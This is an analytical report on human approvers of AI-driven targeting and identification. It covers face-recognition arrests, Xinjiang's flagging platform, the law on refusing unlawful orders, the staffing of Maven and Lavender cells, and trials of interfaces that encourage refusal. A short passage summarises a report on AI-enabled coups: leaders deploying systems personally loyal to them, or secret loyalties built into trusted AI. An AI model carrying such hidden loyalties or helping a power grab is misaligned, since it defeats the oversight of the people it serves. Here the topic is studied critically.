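A face-recognition search returns a list of lookalikes, and the culprit may not be among them. James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, estimated in 2020 that the software would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time if detectives relied on it alone. By that estimate, a detective working properly would reject almost every lead, but police departments don't generally count the leads they reject.

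Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry still from the shop's camera to his old driving-licence photograph. A detective then put his picture in a line-up for a security contractor, who had not seen the theft and knew the thief only from the same video. She picked Williams, so both identifications in the file came from the same poor image.

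An eyewitness doesn't reliably catch the software's mistakes. The software picks out people who resemble the culprit, so a line-up built around its suggestion puts a lookalike in front of the witness. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after the victim picked her photograph from such a line-up, although she was eight months pregnant and nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant.

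Williams's settlement with the city in June 2024 bars Detroit police from arresting anyone on a face match alone, or on a match followed by a line-up. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime before they show a witness the picture. Such evidence is more likely to reveal that the match is only a lookalike than the second reviewer required by the EU's rule on biometric matches. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's failings and to audit every case since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to get a warrant. Craig rightly blamed sloppy detective work for the arrest, but the new rules also make it harder for such work to lead to another one.

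Most departments have not signed anything like this. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported on 23 departments whose records were detailed enough to examine. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by face recognition with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". The Post knew of at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide, presumably an undercount, because someone who accepts a plea deal may never learn that software identified them. The figures don't show how often officers in the same departments checked a match and rejected it.

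Immigration officers have treated a face match as more than a lead. Since 2025, ICE and border agents have used a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to photograph people in the street and search government databases for their faces. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that a match was a "definitive" determination of someone's status, and that an officer could disregard evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. If that was the practice, officers were allowed to rely on the match even when they had better evidence against it.

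In January 2026, 404 Media reported testimony that the app had returned two different, wrong names for one woman in custody. Two scans of one face can't establish an error rate, but Illinois said in a lawsuit that month that agents had used the app more than 100,000 times. At that volume, even an error rate of one in a thousand would produce about a hundred wrong identifications. The Department of Homeland Security has said the app is lawful and uses a high threshold for a match. A high threshold reduces false matches, but an officer still needs a way to recognise one, and a birth certificate is about the best evidence a person stopped in the street can offer.

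### Xinjiang, June 2017

The police in Xinjiang, in western China, use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to combine data from checkpoints, phones, cameras and home visits and to flag people for investigation. In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked directives on how officials should act on the results. According to one bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's name for the internment camps, and placed 706 under criminal detention.

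That is 67 percent of those flagged. The other third can't be read as an override rate, because some of those people may have been abroad, already locked up or impossible to find.

On paper, local officials decided each case. Another of the leaked bulletins instructed them to investigate, one by one, about 40,000 users of a file-sharing app whom the platform had picked out as suspicious. They were to send anyone they could not clear of suspicion for training, so an officer who found no evidence either way had to detain the person. The officer could refuse only with proof of innocence, and few people can prove that they used an app innocently. Human Rights Watch took apart the phone software that officers used and found that the platform assigned them investigations and collected their reports, so superiors could also see what each officer had done.

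At least one official refused on a large scale. Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county, released more than 7,000 people from the camps without permission, according to internal documents that the New York Times published in 2019. The party removed him from his post, prosecuted him and had his confession read out to other officials. The same documents recorded more than 12,000 investigations in 2017 into party members in Xinjiang accused of failing in the campaign. China's embassy in London called the leaked directives "pure fabrication".

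## The duty to refuse unlawful orders, applied to approvers

In most armies a soldier has a legal duty to refuse some unlawful orders and can go to prison for obeying them. Courts developed this duty in cases where soldiers shot people standing in front of them. An approver working from a file rarely sees the target directly.

### Two massacres and a test

On 29 October 1956, hours before Israel attacked Egypt in Sinai, an Israeli colonel moved the start of the nightly curfew in a group of Arab villages from nine o'clock to five. A major asked him what to do about civilians who came home without knowing about the change. The colonel said he wanted no sentiment and no arrests, and added an Arabic phrase meaning "God have mercy on them", according to Bilsky, in *Kufr Qassem*. Border police at Kafr Qasim killed 49 people. Most commanders of platoons enforcing the same curfew in neighbouring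 villages let latecomers go home.

Judge Benjamin Halevi wrote that a warning must fly "like a black flag" over a manifestly unlawful order, whose illegality "pierces the eye and revolts the heart". He also described this illegality as "appearing on the face of the order itself", in a passage quoted in London's *The blatantly illegal order of the 'regulation bill'*. Halevi excluded illegality that only legal scholars could detect, so a soldier must still obey an order with that kind of defect.

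The American test comes from the case of William Calley, a lieutenant whom a court martial convicted of murdering 22 villagers at My Lai in 1968. Calley testified that his captain had ordered him to kill everyone, which the captain denied. The military judge explained that an unlawful order excuses the person who obeys it unless he knew it was unlawful or "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Calley's lawyers wanted a lower standard, that of a person of "the commonest understanding". According to ICRC's *United States, United States v. William L. Calley, Jr*, the appeal court replied that even the most ignorant soldier in Vietnam must have known he could not kill these people. In *United States v. Calley*, Chief Judge Darden dissented because he thought the test was too strict for combat and would punish men whose training had made them reluctant to challenge a superior.

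Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), allows a defence of superior orders only if the defendant was legally obliged to obey the order and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. The drafters chose this rule because of the gravity of those crimes, according to *Historical Origins of International Criminal Law* (2015). The rule does not cover war crimes, so an approver can still raise the defence against the charge they are most likely to face, a strike on civilians.

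Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law* sets out the Red Cross's collection of customary rules, which are similar to the treaty's. Rule 154 gives every combatant a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Under Rule 155, obeying an order is no excuse for someone who knew the act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly unlawful. Ney (2020), then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, told American troops that they must refuse "clearly illegal orders" to violate the law of war.

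When an order isn't obviously unlawful, the law favours obedience. American court-martial rules allow a court to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate disobeys it at his own risk. The inference doesn't cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, calls orders that are unlawful on their face rare and notes that there is little case law about the rest.

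### Is there an order to refuse?

Software holds no rank, so when a program nominates a warehouse, nobody has ordered the approver to strike it. An approver who consents to a bad nomination therefore can't plead superior orders. For the same reason, refusing the nomination isn't disobedience. The commander put the approver there to accept or reject nominations.

The orders come from the people around the software.

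| What the approver receives | Is it an order? | What saying no amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| The software nominates a warehouse | No | Doing the job |
| "Clear the queue by six" | Yes, and it looks lawful | Disobedience, if the approver won't start |
| "Approve any strike expected to kill five civilians or fewer" | Yes, a general one | Disobedience, unless the rule is unlawful |
| "Approve this one" | Yes, a direct one | Disobedience, unless the strike is unlawful |

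The last two rows can lead to different charges. Article 90 of the American military code covers wilful disobedience of a superior officer, and according to another Lawfare article, it applies only if the order was directed specifically to that subordinate. It allows a death sentence in time of war. Breaking a general order or regulation falls under Article 92, which carries lighter penalties. A commander can therefore turn a routine refusal into one of the gravest military offences by personally telling the approver to approve the warehouse. Giving that order also makes the commander responsible for any war crime that follows, so the commander has a reason to complain about the backlog instead.

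An order to "clear the queue by six" can conceal an unlawful instruction. If the queue holds 600 names and one approver has ten hours, each name gets a minute. An approver who takes ten minutes a name will finish 60 and leave 540, and may be charged with neglecting his duty. He could argue in his defence that a faster review was unlawful because it skipped checks the army could have made. The argument is respectable, but officers and lawyers could debate it at length, so the deadline is not manifestly unlawful.

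An approver who believes that one proposed target, listed as a warehouse, is a furniture depot can refuse it and keep reviewing the others, but one who thinks the whole list is unreliable, or the campaign wrong, has to refuse the job of approving targets. To win at a court martial, that person would have to show that the job was unlawful, even though most of the targets may meet the army's own standard. The law on unlawful orders is therefore least useful to someone who objects to a policy, unless the policy is itself a crime.

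If a government imprisons everyone who organised a strike, as part of a widespread attack on civilians, that may be a crime against humanity. Article 33 of the Rome Statute treats orders to commit such crimes as manifestly unlawful. But an approver in one city would see only forty names with valid-looking warrants, not the wider attack. If the legislature had already banned strikes, the approver also couldn't object that organising one is legal, which would otherwise be the most obvious ground for refusing.

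### Illegality that isn't in the file

Calley fired at people in a ditch with his muzzle within five feet of them. One of his defences was that his superiors had told him only the enemy would be in the village. The court answered that this made no difference. Soldiers may not kill unresisting prisoners even if they are enemies, so what Calley could see at the ditch was enough to convict him.

Whether a strike is lawful can depend on facts missing from the approver's file. It may be lawful to bomb a fighter asleep at home, if the expected harm to others isn't excessive, but not to bomb his cousin, who has the same name and borrowed his phone. The files on the two men can look identical. At Minab, the American database described the primary school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and an order to strike such a facility in wartime is lawful on its face.

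Italian law explicitly allows someone who obeys an unlawful order to escape liability if a mistake of fact led him to believe the order was legitimate, as Sergio (2026) discusses in *Fulfilment of duty and unlawful orders*. This is fair to approvers, but it also means that if an army shows them less information, fewer will have a duty to refuse or be guilty when they don't.

Courts are lenient with soldiers who obey unlawful orders because soldiers have to decide under fire. The Calley court accepted that nobody can make "a refined legal judgment" in the stress of combat. This reason for leniency is weaker for someone who approves planned strikes from an office. London, an Israeli columnist, argues that the black flag test binds anyone who works under a superior, including civilians, and that officials with plenty of time to think deserve harsher punishment than soldiers. By that reasoning,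 a caseworker approving deportations has less excuse than a gunner. When an approver has too little time to think, someone in the same headquarters has usually set the time limit.

### The duties to check, to doubt and to cancel

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has signed but not ratified, requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The Red Cross treats this as a customary rule that binds every party to a conflict. An approver whose consent is formally necessary is surely among those who decide. An approver who relies on a file that looks in order hasn't met the duty if a recent photograph was available and nobody asked for one.

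Under the protocol, a person is also presumed to be a civilian if his status is unclear, and a similar presumption applies to houses and schools. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual long rejected such a presumption, arguing that it would probably increase the risk to civilians. Since July 2023, the manual has required decision-makers to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective, according to Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) calls the change a well-meant mistake that could endanger civilians and troops. An enemy who knows that doubt protects him has more reason to dress as a civilian and hide among civilians.

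Even a strict presumption would probably not have saved the school at Minab, because the database entry indicated that it was a military objective. A presumption that helps people when the file has no information about them does little when that information is false.

A displayed score also changes the approver's legal position. An approver who sees that a man is 60 percent likely to be a fighter would find it hard to claim later that he had no doubt. If the screen reads "confirmed", the same approver looks innocent. Additional Protocol I requires that a person be presumed civilian in case of doubt, but Britain declared on ratifying it that it would apply this rule only where substantial doubt remained after an assessment. No treaty sets a percentage for how much doubt is enough. A designer who shows the uncertainty helps the approver decide but also exposes him to blame, so a commander may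 prefer a screen that reads "confirmed".

The third duty is to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Britain also declared that this duty binds only people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel. That limit is sensible for a bomb-loader, but it also means that an approver with a nominal veto has no duty to cancel. An army can therefore relieve its approvers of the duty by taking away their power to cancel.

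Woodcock and Dorsey worry that speed will also weaken these duties. What counts as "feasible" or "reasonable" depends on what competent commanders normally do, and if they normally approve a thousand targets a day, spending an hour checking one may come to look unreasonable. Breaching the duty to verify makes the state responsible, but it is not by itself a war crime. To convict an individual, a prosecutor has to prove that the person had the required state of mind.

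### When approving unread is a crime

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher writing for Opinio Juris, considers a model that labels someone a target because he is male, of fighting age and connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. He writes that killing on that output alone would be "reckless and undeniably criminal". Woodcock and Dorsey are more guarded about Minab, writing that relying on data known to be outdated is arguably reckless disregard and not a genuine accident.

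Recklessness means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and whether it is enough for a war crimes conviction depends on the court. In the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a reckless attack on civilians can count as wilful. The ICC's statute requires intent and knowledge, and its judges ruled in the Bemba case in 2009 that ordinary recklessness does not meet that standard. Marta Bo, an international criminal lawyer, has examined the gap this could leave when people use autonomous weapons. An approver who hopes the man on the screen is a fighter, but doesn't care enough to make sure, may fall into that gap. American military law covers more, including murder by an inherently dangerous act done with wanton disregard for life, and manslaughter by culpable negligence.

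A prosecutor might instead allege wilful blindness, the deliberate avoidance of a fact one suspects. Under the US Supreme Court's test, from a 2011 patent case, the person must have believed there was a high probability that the fact was true and taken deliberate steps not to learn it. An approver working through a list that is wrong one time in ten, as Lavender's reportedly was, believes that each man on it is 90 percent likely to be a fighter, so he doesn't believe there is a high probability that any particular man is a civilian. But if he approves a hundred such names unread, and the errors are independent, the chance that all hundred are fighters is about 0.003 percent. He can be practically certain that he has approved the killing of at least one civilian, even though he doesn't know which man it was.

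An approver can't be a criminal merely because he is certain that some of his approvals will be mistaken. A careful reviewer who cut the error rate to 2 percent would still almost certainly make a mistake in a thousand approvals, so by that standard every commander in a long campaign would be guilty. The careless reviewer differs because he skipped easy checks. The law on wilful blindness fits better when something in the file itself raised the approver's suspicion, such as a supposed rocket engineer aged 81, and he closed the file without reading on.

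Brian Cox, a former American military lawyer, disagreed with Elliott in a comment on the article. He wrote that not every file needs a lawyer's review, and that a missing review doesn't show that an army is lawless. He also warned against basing accusations on unnamed sources. He thought the facts could also reasonably be read to mean that the Israeli army used its technology to comply with the law and reduce harm. But Cox said he had reviewed thousands of target packets himself and had sometimes averted strikes that would have killed civilians.

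Elliott's figures are also less damning than his language. He estimated that the army was approving about 36 targets an hour in the first days of the war, with perhaps ten lawyers on shift. That gives each lawyer nearly 17 minutes per target, which is short when the target is a house with a family in it but much longer than 20 seconds. The calculation doesn't cover files that no lawyer saw.

American practice so far points away from prosecution. After the Kunduz hospital strike, the military disciplined 16 people administratively and charged none of them with a crime. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said that people typically reserve the term "war crime" for intentional acts. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that after a strike on a school, investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence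 and on any AI output. A Pentagon official said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with "the human operator and the chain of command", though the operator had the least say over the data.

### What American troops say they would do

In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty American troops, and its researchers described the results in *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They're Aware of Their Duty* (Talking Points Memo, 2025). Nine percent said they would "obey any order", 9 percent didn't know and 2 percent had no comment. The other 80 percent recognised a duty to refuse some orders. But only between a third and a half said they would disobey an order to torture prisoners, to starve or shoot civilians, or to destroy a city with a nuclear weapon.

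The lab also varied the order of the questions. Of the troops who were asked the nuclear question first, 69 percent said they would obey, compared with 56 percent of those who had first answered questions about unlawful orders. If about half of the sample got each version, chance would very rarely produce a gap of 13 points. In a separate comparison, an explicit reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised troops' willingness to disobey by 8 points. A few minutes' thought about the law seems to make people more willing to refuse, and an approver working through a queue has little time for that.

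These are answers to a questionnaire, and Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, calls it "a murkier question" whether troops would really disobey, according to UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. The scenarios also describe victims whom the respondent knows to be civilians or prisoners. None involves a file marked "Guard naval facility", so the survey measures willingness to refuse the orders that are easiest to recognise as unlawful.

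In the written answers, one respondent expected President Trump to issue illegal orders, and another wrote, "The new laws will allow it." When describing how they would recognize an illegal order, more respondents cited international law than American law. Others listed indirect ways to refuse, such as asking questions, creating a diversion or "becoming violently ill".

### What refusing has cost

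On 18 November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the armed forces or intelligence agencies, released a video reminding troops that they must refuse illegal orders (The Nation, 2026). "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders," said Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. A former Army lawyer wrote in Deccan Herald's *Trump has put the military in an impossible situation* that he had told thousands of soldiers much the same in routine briefings. Lawfare questioned the word "clear", because most troubling orders are legally ambiguous and a service member who refuses one may turn out to be wrong.

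President Trump called the video "seditious behavior, punishable by DEATH". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings to reduce his retirement rank, which would have cut his pension. Kelly sued. In February a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge blocked the action against Kelly; the government appealed. A captain in a targeting cell, without a Senate seat or a team of lawyers, could reasonably conclude that it is risky to repeat the rule, let alone apply it.

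In the 1990s, Michael New, an American soldier, refused to wear United Nations insignia on his uniform for a deployment to Macedonia because he thought the order was illegal. At his court-martial, the military judge decided whether the order was lawful instead of leaving that question to the panel. The Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces upheld this, and New's bad-conduct discharge stood. Someone who refuses an order therefore has to persuade a single judge, months after disobeying, that it was unlawful.

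Two cases from Israeli intelligence are much closer to an approver's work. In January 2003, after suicide bombers had killed more than twenty people in Tel Aviv, the air force planned to bomb a Fatah building in Gaza. According to the journalist Ronen Bergman, a young officer in Unit 8200, the signals-intelligence unit, had to report when people were inside. He concluded that the strike was meant to kill whoever was there, withheld the report and told his superiors that the order was manifestly unlawful. The strike did not go ahead, because the aircraft were waiting for his report. The army disputed his view of the law and removed him from his post, but did not put him on trial.

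In September 2014, 43 reservists and veterans of the same unit wrote to the prime minister and the army's leaders that they would no longer take part in operations against Palestinians. They objected to spying on people who had nothing to do with violence and to using people's secrets to recruit informants. They were refusing a policy. Many of their colleagues signed a letter against them, and a few months later the army dismissed the 43 from reserve duty. None went to prison, and the unit kept operating.

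James Dursi and Robert Maples, the two soldiers who defied Calley at My Lai, later testified against him. Calley's life sentence was reduced in stages, according to the International Crimes Database's *United States v. William L. Calley Jr*, and he spent about three years under house arrest. The men convicted over Kafr Qasim were pardoned, and Bilsky writes that the security services promoted them. A soldier who pays more attention to what happened to these men afterward than to the court judgments might not see that obeying was more dangerous than refusing.

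### What the law protects

American law protects soldiers who report suspected violations far better than it protects those who refuse orders. The Military Whistleblower Protection Act forbids reprisals against service members who tell Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command about what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, even if they are mistaken. An approver could use it to report that his cell spends 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. But if he stops approving strikes because he reasonably but mistakenly believes his orders are unlawful, he may still be convicted. He also can't take a secret target file to a newspaper or to a lawyer who lacks clearance.

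That last restriction matters because a soldier who doubts an order most needs independent advice, and the judge advocate in the headquarters works for the commander. The Orders Project (2025), part of the non-profit National Institute of Military Justice, puts troops in touch with experienced outside lawyers. It explains that troops can be punished for disobeying a lawful order, and also for obeying one that later proves unlawful. Its lawyers can explain the rules to an approver, but they can't tell him whether the target really is a warehouse.

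Since the 1980s, a statute has protected most federal civilian employees, but not soldiers, from retaliation for refusing an order that would require them to break the law. In 2017 Congress extended it to orders that would require breaking a rule or regulation. The statute covers immigration officers but not the main intelligence agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the target database. An ICE officer ordered to detain someone unlawfully can therefore invoke the protection, but a civilian DIA analyst ordered to certify a ten-year-old entry as current cannot.

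## Who staffs the approval loop

Legal protection for refusing helps only people whose job gives them a chance to refuse. A government decides how many of those jobs exist and who gets them.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps spent several years working with software companies to direct artillery and missile fire through Maven. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that roughly 20 people in the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff.

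The comparison is loose because Probasco doesn't explain how anyone measured performance, and no public account gives the share of wrong targets in either cell. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, date the result to 2022, whereas CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* places it in exercises in 2023 and 2024. The older cell's staff of thousands did not guarantee good vetting. It had a reputation for efficiency, but Human Rights Watch found after the invasion that none of the fifty acknowledged air strikes on Iraqi leaders had killed the intended person.

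Maven flags images for analysts and took over moving information between analysts, the people who choose targets and the units that fire. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the project, told an interviewer that people used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If that held for all 2,000 staff in 2003, they did as much analysis as about 60 full-time analysts. Twenty people who only analysed would do a third as much, a much smaller drop than the one from 2,000 people to 20. The estimate may understate the earlier analysis, because some of the people who carried photographs between terminals would also have looked at them.

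Nobody has published how many of the 20 could refuse. Maven routes each request to the chain of command, so one officer may hold the formal veto on a given strike. Others in or near a cell can still stop a nomination or try to stop one.

| Person | How they can say no | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Discards a detection | The unit's commander |
| Targeting officer | Leaves a target off the list | The commander, who also influences promotion |
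| Military lawyer | Advises against the strike | The commander, or the service's senior lawyers |
| Civilian-harm adviser | Argues against the strike | Whoever funds the post |
| Company engineer | Warns that the software is failing | The company or its customer |
| Commander | Withholds approval | Superiors, up to the president |

Army leaders hoped that Maven would let firing units make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets. Twenty people dividing those decisions and doing nothing else would have 72 seconds for each. One commander reviewing every decision would have 3.6 seconds.

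The journalist Katrina Manson told GZERO Media (2026) about an artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps when it was passing targets to Ukraine, agreed with her that Maven was a weapons system and expected all of this to become automated. His view that Maven is a weapons system is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, which excludes most software that only recommends targets.

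### Who is qualified to doubt

Israel had many more people doing this work. A 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, reported that about 300 soldiers staffed the army's target centre around the clock in the first weeks of the Gaza war. If they worked eight-hour shifts and half of them vetted nominations, they had 1,200 person-hours a day for vetting. The army was striking about 430 targets a day, so each target could have had nearly three person-hours.

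The estimate excludes nominations that the centre vetted but never used. The historian Adam Raz calculated a peak rate of two strikes a minute, which, if kept up all day, would leave 25 minutes per strike. So headcount alone doesn't explain checks that lasted seconds. The orders about what to check probably mattered more.

The soldiers whom the Post's source called poorly trained served in the Gaza division, not the target centre, and sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all. A field division is a likely place for this because it gets the software without the specialists who know its faults.

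According to one of the Post's sources, 60 percent of Unit 8200's staff worked in engineering and technology by October 2023, twice the share of a decade earlier. Under Yossi Sariel, who took command in 2021, the unit cut Arabic specialists and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and an internal audit found that some of the language software misinterpreted key slang. An approver who doesn't read Arabic can't check the intercept for such errors and has to rely on the software.

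Former commanders told the Post that the unit had also lost its "culture of warning", in which a low-level analyst could go over her boss's head and brief a senior commander. An experienced analyst who had found Hamas's plan for breaching the border could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. Her warning concerned an enemy attack, but an analyst who can't reach commanders about that is unlikely to reach them with an objection to a strike. The former commanders may be settling scores with Sariel, who has said he will step down. In a book he wrote before taking the post, he argued that people had become a "human bottleneck" that slowed target production in wartime. Supporters add that a small country surrounded by enemies has to act quickly.

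In the United States the shortage began before AI was widely used. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who first led Project Maven, called targeting a moribund career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism, The Decoder reports. He said he could barely find people for the jobs in 2017. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. A generation of officers who tracked individuals for drone strikes had little practice at keeping records on thousands of buildings current, which may partly explain how a school stayed on the target list at Minab.

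### The staff whose job was to object

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian deaths, with specialists in the major commands and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near Washington. Some of these specialists acted as a "red team", arguing against proposed strikes. By the start of the Iran war the staff had fallen from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time, according to a ProPublica investigation published by Defense One as *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). By the same account, the cuts reduced Central Command's team from 16 people to one, though other accounts put the original number at ten. The command had said it needed at least nine.

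Hegseth considered the programme "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality", according to the officials ProPublica interviewed. The Army's acting secretary called it redundant. Early in 2025 Hegseth asked the top commanders whether to cut 65 percent of the staff, keep a small office in Washington or close the programme. Nine chose the 65 percent cut. The commands for nuclear weapons and cyber operations rejected all three options and asked to keep everything.

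Central Command warned Hegseth that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification", and General Kurilla, who then led the command, appealed to him to keep the programme. Kurilla had championed Maven at the 18th Airborne Corps and judged its developers by how efficient they made targeting, so he evidently saw no conflict between fast targeting and having people challenge it. Hegseth overrode the commanders. In April 2026 his policy chief proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, about as many as the commanders' preferred option would have kept.

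The cuts also interrupted training. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had completed none of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of fiscal 2025. The Army had revived its red-team school in 2023 and then stopped paying for instructors. Career tracks for specialists in civilian harm were unfinished, so an officer who took up the work had no obvious next job in it. The Intercept (2026) reported that the center had given basic training to 212 people. By comparison, Maven had more than 20,000 users by May 2025.

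Hegseth is only partly to blame for this. The inspector general also found that slow hiring and poor guidance had held the programme back before he arrived, and that the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for which task until December 2024. The Pentagon's policy office replied that reviews were under way and rejected the recommendation that it draw up a plan for complying with the law. The Joint Staff said the department still met its legal duties. A former head of harm assessments at the center called the inspector general's findings a "whitewash", according to The Intercept (2026).

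More staff would not have helped if commanders were free to ignore them. Common Dreams, citing CNN, reports that before the Minab strike, senior officials received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was out of date, but bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency". The people who sent them had no authority to take a building off the list.

### Whose careers depend on whom

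In February 2025 Hegseth moved to replace the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said they weren't well suited to the job and that he wanted sound constitutional advice from lawyers who did not act as "roadblocks". He also said that such senior officers had in effect been choosing one another. A defence secretary may reasonably want advisers he trusts, and an overcautious lawyer who blocks lawful strikes can get soldiers killed.

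The military's top lawyers do not sit in targeting cells, but they have a large say in the postings of the lawyers who do. Federal law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with the independent advice that military lawyers give commanders, but it did not stop Hegseth from replacing the top lawyers. A captain advising on strikes could conclude that a single objection is safe but that a reputation for objecting would hurt their career. There is no public evidence that any lawyer has kept quiet for this reason, and such evidence would be hard to find because a lawyer who keeps quiet leaves no written record of the objection.

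Company engineers also depend on the army, though indirectly, through their employer. Probasco's team watched them work beside soldiers in exercises, and Palantir's engineers accompanied the corps on several deployments. They don't approve targets. They may know better than anyone else in the room when the software is going wrong, but their employer earns money only while the army keeps using it.

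A whole company can refuse, but with limited effect. After its employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract, but its algorithms were used in Afghanistan until the contract ended. Another firm then maintained them until Apple bought that firm in 2020. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude, which would have removed the company's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. CSIS reports that SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

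A force that selects people unlikely to object may not need to remove objectors later. Maven's early team asked applicants why they wanted the job, and one answered, "I want to reduce the non-American population." Kraus writes that the team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered him the job. Three people told the Post that several Unit 8200 leaders considered resistant to AI lost their positions. In September 2025 Hegseth told hundreds of generals and admirals that anyone whose heart sank at his words should resign. An officer who can't carry out lawful policy probably should resign, but if officers follow Hegseth's advice, the force also loses the people most likely to object to unlawful policy.

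### Fewer people to win over

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in a 2025 report, *AI-Enabled Coups*, that a small group could use AI to seize power because AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. The report describes three routes: leaders could deploy systems personally loyal to them, someone could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

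The three are writing mainly about AI far more capable than Maven, which still leaves people to launch the missiles. But a missile crew may get only coordinates, and the cell that knows what building is there, and could object because of it, has already shrunk.

How much the shrinkage matters depends on how many people in the cell hold a real veto and how carefully the government picks them. Suppose one person in twenty would refuse a given order, each decides independently, and screening for loyalty cuts that share to one in a hundred.

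| People in a cell of 20 who can stop the order | Chance that at least one refuses, no screening | With screening |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% |

Approvers are also easier to screen when there are fewer of them. A leader can interview 20 people personally, but he would need a bureaucracy to vet 2,000, and some of its members might object too.

A small expert team, however, may refuse better than a large, hurried one. Most of the 2,000 people in 2003 could not have stopped a strike, and the 300 people in Israel's target centre did not prevent the worst shortcuts. Skilled users, by contrast, have rejected Maven. Special operators in Somalia found its first version useless and disconnected it, and soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps switched off algorithms when they saw accuracy drop. West Point cadets also followed bad advice less often than the public did.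 Experts are also hard to replace, so one who threatens to leave a cell of 20 has more leverage than a clerk among thousands.

All of these people refused bad software, and their commanders presumably wanted working software too. Their refusals support the reply when the problem is a mistake. Skill helps less against an order to arrest everyone who organised a strike, because the experts would be refusing something that works. The 43 Israeli intelligence reservists who refused were experts, and their unit carried on without them.

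Maven may also be making the experts easier to replace. By early 2026 every American combatant command had licences for it, and CSIS, extrapolating from Palantir's growth claims, estimates that it now has roughly 80,000 users. If one cell of 20 refuses a list, a commander may be able to send it to another cell that already knows the software.

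## Trials of ways to make refusal more likely

A commander who can't hire more approvers can still change what approvers see on screen, what questions they must answer and what happens after they answer. Researchers have tested many such changes on students, radiologists and paid online participants. Almost all of these experiments counted how often people accepted wrong advice, which measures how well people catch mistakes but is weak evidence of whether they would refuse a policy.

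### Answering before the machine does

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, so one remedy is to have them write down their own answer before they see the machine's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's opinion together with the image. The other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's opinion and could then revise it.

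| | AI shown at once | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a finding when the AI flagged it | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on the clearest findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | 191 seconds | 189 seconds |

Radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and they took no extra time. With only 19 radiologists, the differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The AI performed better overall than either group, so some of the radiologists' disagreements with it were mistakes.

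After committing to a diagnosis, the radiologists changed only 70 of 10,560, and they deferred to the AI in about 5 percent of the cases where it disagreed with them. In those cases, they were also less inclined than the other group to ask for a colleague's opinion. A reviewer trained this way would resist a bad nomination, but would probably also stick to a bad refusal.

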